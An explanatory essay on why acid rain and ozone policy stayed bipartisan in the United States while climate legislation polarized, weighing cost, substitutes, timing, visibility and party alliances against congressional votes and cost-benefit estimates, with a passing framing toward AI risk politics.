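# Why acid rain and ozone depletion stayed bipartisan in the United States while climate change polarized, and which pattern AI risk resembles

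## The three pollution problems and the proposed explanations

American politicians took up acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change between the 1970s and 2010. Most Republicans and most Democrats acted together on the first two. The United States joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting ozone-depleting chemicals, under Ronald Reagan, and in 1990 George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that capped the main emissions behind acid rain. Climate change started out similarly, with both presidential candidates promising action in 1988, but by 2009 votes in Congress split almost entirely by party. Economists, legal scholars and journalists have offered several explanations for the difference. Each implies a different forecast of how the parties will come to treat AI risk, meaning large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence through misuse or loss of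 human control.

### How each pollutant does its damage

Acid rain begins mostly with the sulfur in coal. When a power plant burns coal, the sulfur combines with oxygen to form sulfur dioxide (SO2). The wind carries the gas away, and it reacts with water, oxygen and other chemicals to form sulfuric acid. Nitrogen oxides from power plants and vehicles form nitric acid in the same way. The acids reach the ground in rain, snow or fog, or as dry particles that the next rain washes into soil and streams. Ordinary rain has a pH of about 5.6 and acid rain usually 4.2 to 4.4, according to *What is Acid Rain?*, a primer from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each whole step on the pH scale is a tenfold change in acidity, so acid rain is about 16 to 25 times as acidic as ordinary rain.

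Power generation accounts for about two thirds of the SO2. The economists Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) point out in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that earlier clean-air rules had made acid rain worse. To meet local air standards in the 1970s, utilities built more than 400 tall stacks, many of them over 500 feet high. The stacks cleaned the local air by releasing the gas high enough that it came down as acid tens or hundreds of miles away. Almost all of the dirtiest plants were east of the Mississippi, and the forests and lakes that people most wanted to protect were in the Northeast, so the dispute over acid rain set regions against each other. The federal program, later rules and changes in the energy industry have together cut annual SO2 from power plants by over 95 percent, according to EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results*. Reilly (2026), in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down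 on coal power*, reported that SO2 emissions from coal plants rose more than 18 percent in 2025, to 705,000 tons, which is still a small fraction of the 15.9 million tons that power plants emitted in 1990.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it sits in the stratosphere, about 9 to 18 miles up, where it absorbs UVB, a band of ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigeration and foams. They hardly react with anything near the ground and do not dissolve in rain, so they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, a trip that can take two to five years. There intense ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) then goes through a two-step cycle with ozone (O3) and single oxygen atoms (O):

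Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

The first step destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another. One chlorine atom can destroy over 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, according to EPA's *Basic Ozone Layer Science*.

Spray cans were at first the largest American source of CFC emissions. In the late 1970s, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and two other agencies proposed a ban on CFC propellants, which they expected to cut the country's CFC emissions by about 60 percent. World production kept growing afterward because industry found new uses for CFCs in refrigeration, insulation and firefighting. EPA now expects the ozone layer to recover almost fully to its pre-1980 state by the middle of this century.

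Carbon dioxide (CO2) changes the planet's heat balance. Sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which gives off much of that energy as infrared radiation. CO2 and other greenhouse gases absorb part of the radiation and re-emit it in all directions, including back down. When CO2 increases, less energy leaves for space than arrives from the Sun until the planet has warmed enough to restore the balance. Doubling CO2 from its pre-industrial level would by itself warm the Earth by about 1 °C, according to the Royal Society's *The Basics of Climate Change*. Feedbacks amplify this warming. Warmer air holds more water vapor, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight. For 10,000 years before the nineteenth century, the atmosphere's CO2 concentration stayed between 260 and 280 parts per million. In May 2026, the month of the yearly peak, it reached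 432, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million*. The National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025) calls the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute".

CO2 has no dominant source comparable to the coal plant or the spray can. Transportation produced 38 percent of American energy-related CO2 in 2025, power plants 30 percent, industry 20 percent, and homes and commercial buildings 12 percent, according to the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026). Coal accounted for 17 percent of the total, compared with 45 percent for petroleum and 37 percent for natural gas, according to EIA's *What are U.S. energy-related carbon dioxide emissions by source and sector?*. A law that covered only coal would exclude more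 than four fifths of these emissions.

In other respects ozone depletion and climate change look alike. The legal scholar Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, lists seven similarities, including that the gases come from many countries and stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, that no country can solve either problem alone, that much of the harm falls on future generations, and that the United States was a leading contributor to both (it accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s). None of these shared features can explain by itself why the politics diverged, which rules out the common first guess that climate change polarized because its harm is global and slow.

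### From the ozone theory to the failed climate bill

- **1974.** The chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere and so destroy ozone.
- **Late 1970s.** Federal agencies banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans.
- **1987.** The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to cut certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*.
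- **1988.** The Senate approved the treaty unanimously. The NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had already begun. George H. W. Bush and his Democratic opponent, Michael Dukakis, both promised to act on it, as recounted in Time's *Climate Change Used to Be a Bipartisan Issue. Here’s What Changed*.
- **1990.** Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments. Title IV put SO2 from power plants under cap-and-trade, a limit on total emissions that the government divides into permits for polluters to buy and sell. Title VI gave EPA the power to protect the ozone layer.
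- **1997.** Negotiators agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty with emission limits for industrialized countries only.
- **2001.** George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol.
- **2009.** The House narrowly passed the Waxman-Markey bill, a cap-and-trade system for CO2 across the whole economy, with hardly any Republican votes.
- **July 2010.** The Senate abandoned its attempt to pass a companion bill.

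### Polarization, sorting and the partisan gap

Party polarization means that the two parties' positions move apart, on one issue or in general. The partisan gap on an issue is the difference, in percentage points, between Democrats and Republicans on the same vote or survey question. Neither term refers to how popular a measure is. The invented figures below assume two parties of equal size.

| Invented measure | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Everyone | Partisan gap |
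|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 24% | 26% | 4 points |
| B | 86% | 82% | 84% | 4 points |
| C | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |

Measure A is unpopular in both parties but not polarized. If opinion moved from A to C, overall support would almost double, but the issue would become bitterly partisan.

In the Senate, the Kyoto Protocol was close to a real measure A. Bush cited a 95–0 vote in his 2001 letter rejecting the treaty, and Sunstein describes the opposition as unanimous and bipartisan. A vote on one treaty's terms does not show what senators thought about climate action in general. But because opposition to the treaty was bipartisan, a good explanation of why the United States rejected it may still fail to explain the partisan gap.

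Party sorting is a separate process in which liberals gather in one party and conservatives in the other. It can open a gap in support between the parties without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 80 percent of liberals and 20 percent of conservatives favor some measure, and that each party is half liberal and half conservative. Support is then 50 percent in both parties. If people switch parties until 90 percent of Democrats are liberals and 90 percent of Republicans are conservatives, Democratic support rises to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 percent and Republican support falls to 26 percent, a gap of 48 points.

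When the parties mirror each other in this way, the gap between them equals (2s − 1) × d, where s is the share of each party that belongs to its own ideological camp and d is the difference between liberals and conservatives on the issue. The gap can widen because s rose, d rose, or both, and an observer cannot tell which from a party-line vote alone.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

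Sunstein's explanation is cost. He argues that the United States judged both the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols by their costs and benefits to itself. The benefits of Montreal so far exceeded the abatement cost (the cost of cutting the pollutant) that the country would have gained even by acting alone. Prominent analyses of Kyoto found that the United States would pay a great deal and gain little. He thought American participation in Kyoto unlikely "no matter the political affiliation of the relevant president". That claim is about the whole country and, read strictly, predicts that such a measure will fail in both parties. Cost can explain a partisan gap only with a further assumption, for instance that the measures cost one party's voters more, or that conservatives object more to expensive regulation. The gap should then grow with the expected cost, so cheap climate measures should draw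 votes from both parties, and a costly ozone or acid rain measure should have divided them. Testing this requires the estimates lawmakers had at the time rather than the eventual costs.

A second explanation is that companies have less reason to fight a ban when they can sell a substitute, meaning a product or process that does the same job with less harm. Sunstein credits American companies with leading the development of CFC substitutes, whereas companies sharply opposed limits on greenhouse gases. If substitutes drive the politics, firms should change their position first, followed by the politicians close to them. The partisan gap on climate should also narrow as alternatives to fossil fuels get cheaper. But substitutes are rarely perfect, so the explanation depends heavily on what counts as one. In spray cans, for example, hydrocarbon propellants cost less than CFCs but were highly flammable,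 according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*.

Schmalensee and Stavins put more weight on timing. When Congress debated the 1990 amendments, they write, positions on environmental issues typically depended on geography, especially how urban a place was and which fuels it relied on, and each party had members on both sides. By 2009 the parties had moved apart on virtually everything, through what the two economists call the "gradual disappearance of moderates". They consider four possible causes: primary elections in which mostly the firmest partisans vote, redistricting that leaves more seats safe for one party, like-minded households settling near each other, and campaign costs that protect incumbents. On this account, climate legislation split the parties because it came up late. Any new regulatory fight of the 2000s should then have split them too, whatever the regulation's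 cost, and so should ozone and acid rain if Congress reopened those laws. The gap on climate should also have widened at about the same pace as the gap on unrelated issues. If it widened much faster, timing explains at most part of the split.

The most obvious explanation is visibility. Acid rain damaged statues, buildings and monuments, according to *Reducing Acid Rain*. Nobody can see ozone thinning, but from the early 1980s there was an ozone "hole" over Antarctica (strictly, a large area with extremely little ozone), and people were familiar with skin cancer. CO2 is colorless, and much of its harm comes through weather, which varies anyway. If visibility explains the difference, partisan gaps should shrink after visible damage and be smaller among people who have lived through it. But visible harm might raise concern equally in both parties without narrowing the gap, as in the difference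 between measures A and B.

The last explanation concerns the alliances that leaders and advocates chose. These alliances influence voters through party cues, which are signals from a party's leaders about what position to take. The Bush administration wanted an SO2 target large enough to win over environmental groups and fulfill a campaign pledge, according to Schmalensee and Stavins. On climate, by contrast, Time reports that Exxon backed groups in the 1990s that sowed doubt about the science, with a particular focus on Republicans because of the party's ties to business. Exxon has said that it meant to support legitimate science and did not set out to deny climate change. Time also reports that under Barack Obama, it became politically damaging for Republicans to support anything the White House was involved in. If alliances matter most, gaps between the parties should open after leaders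 take sides, and the same policy should gain or lose a party's support depending on who sponsors it.

Cap-and-trade looks like an example. Republican administrations from Reagan to George W. Bush championed it, and in 2009 and 2010 conservative Republicans, with some coal-state Democrats, attacked it as "cap-and-tax". But a permit system for one pollutant from power plants is much smaller than one for CO2 across the economy, so the reversal could reflect cost as well as which party sponsored the policy.

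That difficulty affects the whole comparison, because there are three cases and five explanations, and on the usual telling the cases divide the same way on all five. Ozone depletion and acid rain came up early, were cheap to fix, could be addressed with substitutes, did visible harm and had Republican presidents willing to act. Climate legislation came late and had none of these advantages. The explanations also affect one another. A good substitute lowers the abatement cost and makes a company a possible ally, and leaders of well-sorted parties have more to gain from conflict.

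Cases where the explanations predict different outcomes help separate them. In 1988, for example, cutting CO2 was no cheaper than it was later and the harm from climate change was, if anything, harder to see, yet both parties' presidential candidates promised action. This is only weak evidence against the cost and visibility explanations, because a promise did not commit anyone to the expense of cutting emissions and Congress had no major bill to vote on. Votes on ozone chemicals after the parties had sorted are a better test, as are votes on inexpensive climate measures and the experience of countries that faced similar science with different parties. In each, at least one factor changes while some others stay roughly the same. These cases may be enough to show that an explanation is incomplete, but there are too few of them to show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

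## Votes in Congress from 1987 to the present

Congress was initially divided over ozone protection. In August 1976, two years after Molina and Rowland published their theory, the Senate rejected a measure on fluorocarbons 28–64, according to the *1976 Scorecard Vote* (1976) from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members of Congress on votes it selects. In June 1987 the Senate voted 80–2 for a resolution urging the Reagan administration to seek a strong ozone treaty. In March 1988 it approved the Montreal Protocol 83–0 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*). The debate lasted only two minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*.

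The table below lists the main votes since then. Senate percentages are shares of each party's senators who voted, excluding independents.

| Date | Measure | Vote | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1988 | Senate: Montreal Protocol | 83–0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Early 1990 | Senate: Gore amendment on ozone-depleting chemicals | 80–16 | 72% | 92% | 20 points |
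| April 1990 | Senate: clean air bill, first passage | 89–11 | 87% | 91% | 4 points |
| May 1990 | House: clean air bill, first passage | 401–21 | 87% | 96% | 9 points |
| July 1997 | Senate: Byrd-Hagel resolution on climate treaties | 95–0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| October 2003 | Senate: McCain-Lieberman climate bill | 43–55 | 12% | 78% | 66 points |
| June 2009 | House: Waxman-Markey climate bill | 219–212 | 4% | 83% | 79 points |
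| November 2011 | Senate: resolution to overturn a rule on SO2 and nitrogen oxides | 41–56 | 87% | 4% | 83 points |
| June 2012 | Senate: resolution to overturn a rule on mercury from power plants | 46–53 | 89% | 10% | 79 points |

The House percentages come from Schmalensee and Stavins, whose 1990 figures appear to count absent members as not in favor (the 13 percent of House Republicans not in favor is more than the 21 members of both parties who voted no). For the clean air bill, they report only the first votes. After a conference committee merged the two versions, the House agreed to the result 401–25 on October 26 and the Senate 89–10 the next day, according to a chronology EPA (1990) issued when Bush signed the law. The final votes cannot have been very partisan. Even if every opponent had been a Republican, the gap between the parties would have been about 15 points in the House and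 about 23 in the Senate.

The 11 senators who voted no in April were five Democrats and six Republicans (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 55*). All five Democrats came from West Virginia, Illinois and Ohio, states that mined high-sulfur coal or burned a lot of it. The Republicans came from Idaho, Utah, Wyoming, Oklahoma and North Carolina, and were among the most conservative members of the Senate. Coal might explain a vote from Wyoming, but it doesn't explain the votes of both Idaho senators well. The Democratic opposition therefore looks regional and the Republican opposition at least partly ideological, although 11 votes is a small sample. Reporters at the time mostly saw the regional side. When the House passed the final bill, the Los Angeles Times' *New Clean Air Act Passed by House After 10 Years* (1990) described the old divisions as ones between "rival interests and regions".

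By early 1990 there was some partisan division even on ozone. The Senate voted 80–16 for an amendment on reducing ozone-depleting chemicals, proposed by Al Gore, then a Democratic senator from Tennessee. Twelve of the 16 opponents were Republicans, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 33*. A large majority of Republicans still supported the amendment, but no senator had voted against the treaty two years earlier.

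In July 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The Byrd-Hagel resolution advised the president not to sign a climate treaty that bound industrialized countries while exempting developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Its official title, in the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997), refers to "the conditions" for signing an agreement. Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol that December, but Bill Clinton never sent it to the Senate, so the Senate never voted on it. George W. Bush later cited the 95–0 vote in opposing the protocol.

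In October 2003, the Senate held its first vote on a binding limit on greenhouse gases across much of the economy. John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Joseph Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a cap-and-trade system. Six Republicans and 36 Democrats voted for it, and ten Democrats voted against it. The House split similarly on Waxman-Markey six years later, with a sizable minority of Democrats opposed and hardly any Republicans in favor.

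Between the House votes of 1990 and 2009, Democratic support fell from 96 to 83 percent, while Republican support fell from 87 to 4 percent. The bills were very different, so changed views do not account for all of the decline. But most of the decline was among Republicans, so a theory has to explain why their support in particular fell, not just why environmental bills became somewhat harder to pass in general.

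### What the roll calls leave out

A final vote takes place only if party leaders allow it. In 1988 George Mitchell, a Maine Democrat, had a bill to cut annual SO2 emissions by 12 million tons, about half, and nitrogen oxides by 4 million. Majority Leader Byrd, a Democrat from a coal state, refused to schedule a vote. By mid-September, 49 senators, including the Republican leader, Bob Dole, had signed a letter urging him to hold one, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1988 Scorecard Vote* (1988). The League gave senators credit for signing the letter because there was no vote to score. That year's roll calls therefore include nothing about acid rain and don't show that Byrd blocked a bill the Republican leader wanted the Senate to consider. Mitchell replaced Byrd as majority leader in 1989, which removed the obstacle without any senator having to change position.

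The lopsided votes of 1990 also followed closer ones. Senators suspended their floor debate in February while a bipartisan group negotiated privately with the administration, and in March some of their colleagues tried to undo parts of the resulting deal. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Pete Wilson, a California Republican, offered an amendment to restore stronger federal duties to act against smog, which the Senate killed 53–46 (League of Conservation Voters, *1990 Scorecard Vote*, 1990). An attempt to restore stricter standards for cars and fuels failed 52–46 (League of Conservation Voters, *Clean Cars and Clean Fuel*, 1990). Senators disagreed a good deal about how strict the law should be, but once those votes were over, nearly all of them preferred the compromise to no bill.

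It is also impossible to say how many senators would have voted for the acid rain program alone. According to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*, the 1990 bill also covered smog, toxic chemicals and vehicles, and both chambers added a phaseout of ozone-depleting chemicals. A member from Los Angeles might have voted for the smog provisions and a member from Maine for the acid rain title. Combining provisions this way helps bills pass, but it also makes supporters look more united than they are on any single provision.

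The Senate dropped its companion to the Waxman-Markey climate bill without a floor vote. Nobody knows how many Republicans might have supported a compromise that leaders had negotiated as patiently as the one in 1990. Few voiced support publicly, which suggests the number was small.

### Were the parties already divided in 1990?

According to the timing explanation, Congress dealt with ozone and acid rain before the parties moved apart and with climate change afterward. Checking this requires a measure of how divided the parties were in general.

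The standard measure of party polarization in Congress is the distance between the average Republican and the average Democrat on a line from left to right. NOMINATE, a method developed by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, places every member on that line using only roll-call votes. In its simplest form, each vote has two possible outcomes, one at position *y* if the bill passes and one at *n* if it fails. Members prefer the closer outcome, so everyone on one side of the midpoint (*y* + *n*)/2 should vote yes and everyone on the other side no. A computer searches for the positions of members and midpoints that best fit thousands of actual votes. Because real members are not perfectly consistent, the model predicts probabilities, which are near 50 percent for a member close to the midpoint. Schmalensee and Stavins report that studies using this and other measures agree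 that the distance between the parties has been growing for decades. They also cite the political scientists Charles Shipan and William Lowry (2001) as evidence of a divergence on environmental issues in particular.

The method cannot use unanimous votes, because they don't show which members are further left, so the Montreal and Byrd-Hagel votes cannot affect the scores. The scores can also move apart without any member changing an opinion if leaders schedule more votes that divide the parties.

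The League's own ratings are cruder but deal directly with the environment. In 1990 the average Republican senator voted the League's way 32 percent of the time and the average Democrat 65 percent, a gap of 33 points, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *LCV Scorecard 1990* (1990). The House averages were 40 and 68 percent, a gap of 28 points. The clean air bill passed the same year with gaps of 4 and 9 points in the two chambers.

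The League's averages suggest that Schmalensee and Stavins overstate the agreement between the parties when they call bipartisan voting "typical for environmental issues in the 1970s through much of the 1990s". The League's ratings probably exaggerate the ordinary level of disagreement, because an advocacy group has good reason to choose contested votes, which help it tell friends from opponents. Still, the parties clearly had different environmental records by 1990. The League wrote in the same scorecard that environmental issues "cut across party lines at the polls", but it was describing voters.

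So Congress passed the acid rain program when partisan division was moderate. A House Republican average of 40 percent meant that environmental bills could attract many Republican votes if the terms were right. A Republican president had proposed the 1990 bill, and on the day of the first Senate vote, the party's Senate leader predicted that future generations would be grateful for it (Dole, 1990, *Passage of Clean Air Act*).

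Other major bills in 2009 split the parties just as badly as the climate bill did, as we would expect if timing explains the climate vote. No House Republican voted for the economic stimulus, one voted for the House health insurance bill, and none voted for the House bill on financial regulation. The climate bill, Waxman-Markey, got eight Republican votes, slightly more than usual for that Congress. In this comparison, the split over climate change looks like part of a general conflict between the parties.

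The comparison works less well a few years earlier. In July 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which imposed expensive new duties on public companies. The vote was 423–3 in the House and 99–0 in the Senate. Fifteen months later, the vote on the McCain-Lieberman bill showed a 66-point gap between the parties. NOMINATE scores barely move in 15 months, so general polarization cannot explain the difference between the two votes. Sarbanes-Oxley followed recent, very visible scandals, and nobody expected it to raise energy prices. In the early 2000s, the parties could still agree on a new regulation but were already divided on climate. They have since also cooperated to limit HFCs, the CFC replacements that are strong greenhouse gases.

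Republicans and Democrats in Congress split on climate before their parties' leading presidential candidates did. In 2007 all three leading candidates, McCain, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama, supported an economy-wide cap-and-trade system for CO2, according to Schmalensee and Stavins. The legal scholar Jaffe argues in *Melting the Polarization Around Climate Change Politics* (2018) that as late as 2008 leading Republicans and Democrats agreed on what the science implied. He quotes McCain's warning in May 2008 that "time is short and the dangers are great". Jaffe is right about the candidates, but the Senate vote of 2003 shows that McCain was already unusual among Republicans who had to vote on a bill. His nomination shows that a Republican could win it while supporting climate legislation, but it is not evidence that most of his party agreed with him.

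Schmalensee and Stavins also use McCain to explain how polarization spreads. It spreads mostly through elections, as more partisan members replace moderates, but sitting members also adapt. McCain moved to the right in 2010 when a candidate from the Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican Party, challenged him in a primary. If that account is correct, climate policy became politically risky for him mainly because primary voters treated it as a test of loyalty. General polarization made such tests more important, but it did not determine which issues became tests.

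### Later votes on power-plant pollution

The timing explanation also predicts that acid rain would have divided the parties if Congress had taken it up later. Congress has never repealed Title IV, but presidents and members of Congress have revisited the same pollutants several times, and those later efforts are a reasonable test of the prediction.

George W. Bush made the first attempt in 2002 with the Clear Skies Act, which would have greatly tightened the SO2 cap. Democrats objected that the bill would loosen other parts of the Clean Air Act and did nothing about CO2. It died in a Senate committee in March 2005 on a 9–9 vote, with one Republican joining the opponents, so neither chamber voted on it. Democrats were mostly responsible for stopping a Republican president's plan to reduce acid rain pollution, partly because the plan left out climate change.

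Two months later EPA pursued much the same goal through a regulation, the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to reduce SO2 by 70 percent from 2003 levels. North Carolina, several other states and some utilities sued. A federal court struck the rule down in July 2008 but later let it stay in force until EPA could replace it. The Obama administration finished the replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, in July 2011. It allowed much less trading of permits between states because the court had found that unlimited trading violated the Clean Air Act.

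In November 2011 Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, tried to overturn the new rule in the Senate using the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent regulation by simple majority. He lost 41–56, but 39 of the 45 Republicans who voted sided with him, and only two Democrats did. Four of the six Republicans who voted to keep the rule represented New England, which is downwind of the Midwestern plants. Seven months later James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, tried to overturn EPA's limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. He lost 46–53, with votes from 41 Republicans and five Democrats.

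These votes are the best evidence for the timing explanation. In 1990 Republicans voted 39 to 6 for a cap on SO2 from coal plants, and in 2011 they voted 39 to 6 to overturn a rule limiting it, though the gas was the same and damaged the same forests and lakes. Congress had settled the main question about acid rain early, while the issue was bipartisan. When the subject came back, the parties disagreed about it almost as sharply as about climate change.

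The comparison is imperfect, though, because Paul's resolution concerned an additional regulation, on top of the large reductions the 1990 law had already achieved. A senator could reasonably support the first ten million tons of cuts and think the next few million not worth the cost. The new rule was also less flexible than the old trading program, and a Democratic administration had issued it. States and utilities fought Bush's 2005 rule mainly in court, while Republicans fought Obama's in Congress as well. Since the parties were already far apart in 2005, a difference between those two responses would more likely reflect which administration issued the rule, or the stricter design of Obama's, than timing.

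More recent votes are even more partisan and harder to interpret. In 2024 House Republicans voted 214–0 for, and Democrats 200–0 against, a procedural motion to bring up several bills, including one to repeal section 134 of the Clean Air Act, according to ProPublica. That section, which Democrats had added in 2022, created a fund for projects that reduce greenhouse gases. House members nearly always vote with their party on procedural motions, so this vote is weak evidence of their views on air policy. Congress repealed the section in July 2025 with no Democratic votes, but the repeal was a small part of a budget law that also changed taxes and Medicaid, so Democrats had many other reasons to oppose it.

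Much of the conflict has meanwhile moved out of Congress. In 2025 EPA under Donald Trump moved to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal foundation for most federal climate rules. Trump also gave dozens of coal-burning plants a two-year exemption from tightened limits on mercury. Neither step needed a vote. A president can weaken rules that rest on EPA's judgment much more easily than a cap that Congress wrote into law. The acid rain program has that legal protection, which no federal limit on CO2 has ever had, because a coalition that could pass a statute existed in 1990. The statute is still in force, although that coalition no longer exists.

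### Why climate legislation came late

Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the timing itself needs explaining. Scientists knew about the greenhouse effect before they knew about ozone depletion. In 1965, Lyndon Johnson mentioned the buildup of CO2 from fossil fuels in a message to Congress, nine years before Molina and Rowland published their theory of ozone depletion. In 1977, a National Academy of Sciences panel warned that the climatic effects of CO2 might become the main limit on fossil fuel use, and newspapers from Los Angeles to New York put the report on their front pages. The Academy warned in a second report in 1979 that waiting to see what happened could mean waiting until it was too late.

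Jaffe explains that so little followed because the expected damage lay decades or centuries ahead. He repeats a story told by the historian Spencer Weart, in which an official, told by a scientist that global warming might cause problems in fifty years, replied, "Get back to me in forty-nine." One of the scientists who led the 1977 study said it was all right to use coal for another 20 or 30 years as long as the country did not become committed to it.

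By the time Congress voted on binding limits, the parties were much further apart than they had been in the 1970s. But Congress waited partly because the harm seemed distant, and the Byrd-Hagel resolution's warning about economic damage suggests that the expected cost also discouraged action. Timing as an explanation therefore depends partly on the competing explanations of distant harm and expected cost. A problem with earlier visible damage or a cheaper remedy would probably have reached the floor sooner, when more Republicans were willing to vote for environmental laws.

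## Estimates of costs and benefits

Whether a remedy looked cheap enough to vote for depended on the estimates available at the time. Sunstein explains American policy on the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols by their costs and benefits. He claims that officials across the political spectrum had a rough sense of what each treaty would cost and achieve, though he doesn't think senators worked through the figures, and that economists' estimates are a good guide to that sense. His explanation doesn't depend on whether the estimates were correct.

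### What Americans stood to gain from each treaty

| Policy | US costs | US benefits | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | $21 billion | $3,575 billion | about $170 |
| Montreal cuts by the US alone | $21 billion | $1,373 billion | about $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | $325 billion | $12 billion | about 4 cents |
| Kyoto cuts by the US alone | $325 billion | none | nothing |

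The ozone figures come from the EPA and are in 1985 dollars. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures, in 1990 dollars, from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

Nearly all of the benefit of protecting the ozone layer came from better health. EPA projected that without controls, ozone loss would cause over five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 and over 25 million cases of cataracts. Halving CFC use would reduce this to 200,000 deaths and two million cases. If the United States acted alone, it would mostly postpone the damage, because other countries' emissions would keep growing. Ozone loss would fall from 15.7 percent to 10.4 percent in 2050, but only from 50 percent to 49 percent in 2100. Under the treaty, the loss in 2100 would be 1.2 percent.

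A forecast that runs to 2165 is very sensitive to the discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists mark down future benefits. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the rate. In 1988, the present value of a $1 million benefit arriving in 2165 was about $30,000 at a rate of 2 percent and less than $200 at 5 percent. Sunstein reports that the rate used for the ozone figures was relatively low, and he concedes that choosing a low rate implies some altruism toward future Americans, which complicates his picture of a country acting purely in its own material interest.

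The estimated benefits are much smaller over a shorter horizon. Sunstein also presents a rough estimate for the whole world through 2060, based on a 1997 Canadian study, with benefits of about $1.1 trillion and costs of $235 billion, or nearly five dollars of benefit for each dollar spent. These global benefits are less than a third of what EPA calculated for the United States alone through 2165, though the two studies differ in other ways besides their time horizons.

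Later official estimates were also lower than the original ones, though still very favorable. The economist Freeman reports in *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I* that in 1999 EPA put the benefits of the ozone title of the 1990 amendments at $33 billion a year and the costs at $1.8 billion. He thinks the benefit estimate may be too high, because EPA assumed that people would not protect themselves from stronger sunlight and that doctors would not get better at curing melanoma. Even at the low end of EPA's range, benefits were nearly four times costs. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, argues in *Doomsday Déjà vu* that ozone depletion was a much smaller threat than advertised and that replacing CFCs was expensive. But Sunstein found no systematic analysis from the late 1980s that concluded the treaty was against American interests.

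Estimates of Kyoto's cost varied widely. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year by 2010. An industry-funded study projected losses of $2,700 a year per household and 2.4 million jobs. Sunstein considers the industry figures "wildly inflated" but notes that they got a lot of publicity. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated the American cost at $91 billion if the whole world traded emission permits, $325 billion if only the industrialized countries did, which they thought most likely, and $852 billion without effective trading. If the benefit is $12 billion, the treaty's cost to the United States exceeds it in all three cases.

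The benefit was small because the treaty would have done little about warming. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to lower temperatures in 2100 by 0.03 °C. The treaty exempted China, India and other developing countries, did nothing about gases already in the air, and asked industrialized countries to cut emissions only slightly below 1990 levels. The world would gain about $96 billion, a small fraction of the roughly $4 trillion in total damage that Nordhaus and Boyer expected from climate change.

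On these numbers, Montreal and Kyoto differed much more in their benefits than in their costs, although people often summarize the contrast by saying that ozone protection was cheap and climate protection expensive. After adjusting for inflation, Kyoto would have cost the United States about 13 times as much as Montreal, but Montreal's benefits were roughly 350 times Kyoto's. Montreal would have paid for itself many times over even at Kyoto's price, whereas Kyoto would have cost about twice what it was worth to Americans even if it had been as cheap as Montreal. Sunstein's argument is therefore at least as much about a weak treaty as about expensive abatement, and it doesn't imply that every climate policy would have looked like a bad deal.

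### Acid rain passed without a clear surplus

An explanation of bipartisan environmental policy should also fit acid rain, which Sunstein doesn't discuss. The acid rain program now looks like one of the government's best investments. Schmalensee and Stavins estimate its annual benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion and its annual costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion, in 2000 dollars.

| Annual benefit | Billions of 2000 dollars |
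|---|---|
| Fewer early deaths | 50–100 |
| Less illness | 3–7 |
| Clearer views in parks and other recreation areas | 2–3 |
| Clearer views in residential areas | 2–3 |
| Healthier lakes, forests and other ecosystems | 0.5 |

Congress passed the law mainly to protect lakes and forests, which account for less than one percent of the estimated total benefits. On this estimate, the ecological benefits alone might not have covered the program's costs, although at least one study has found that they did. Most of the benefit comes from people breathing in fewer fine sulfate particles, which form from SO2. Most of the evidence that these particles kill people appeared in the decade after the law passed, and even then the estimates were rough. Burtraw, Krupnick and colleagues (1998), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Air Pollutants Related to Acid Rain*, agree that most of the benefit comes from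 fewer early deaths but describe "dramatic uncertainties", especially about the benefits.

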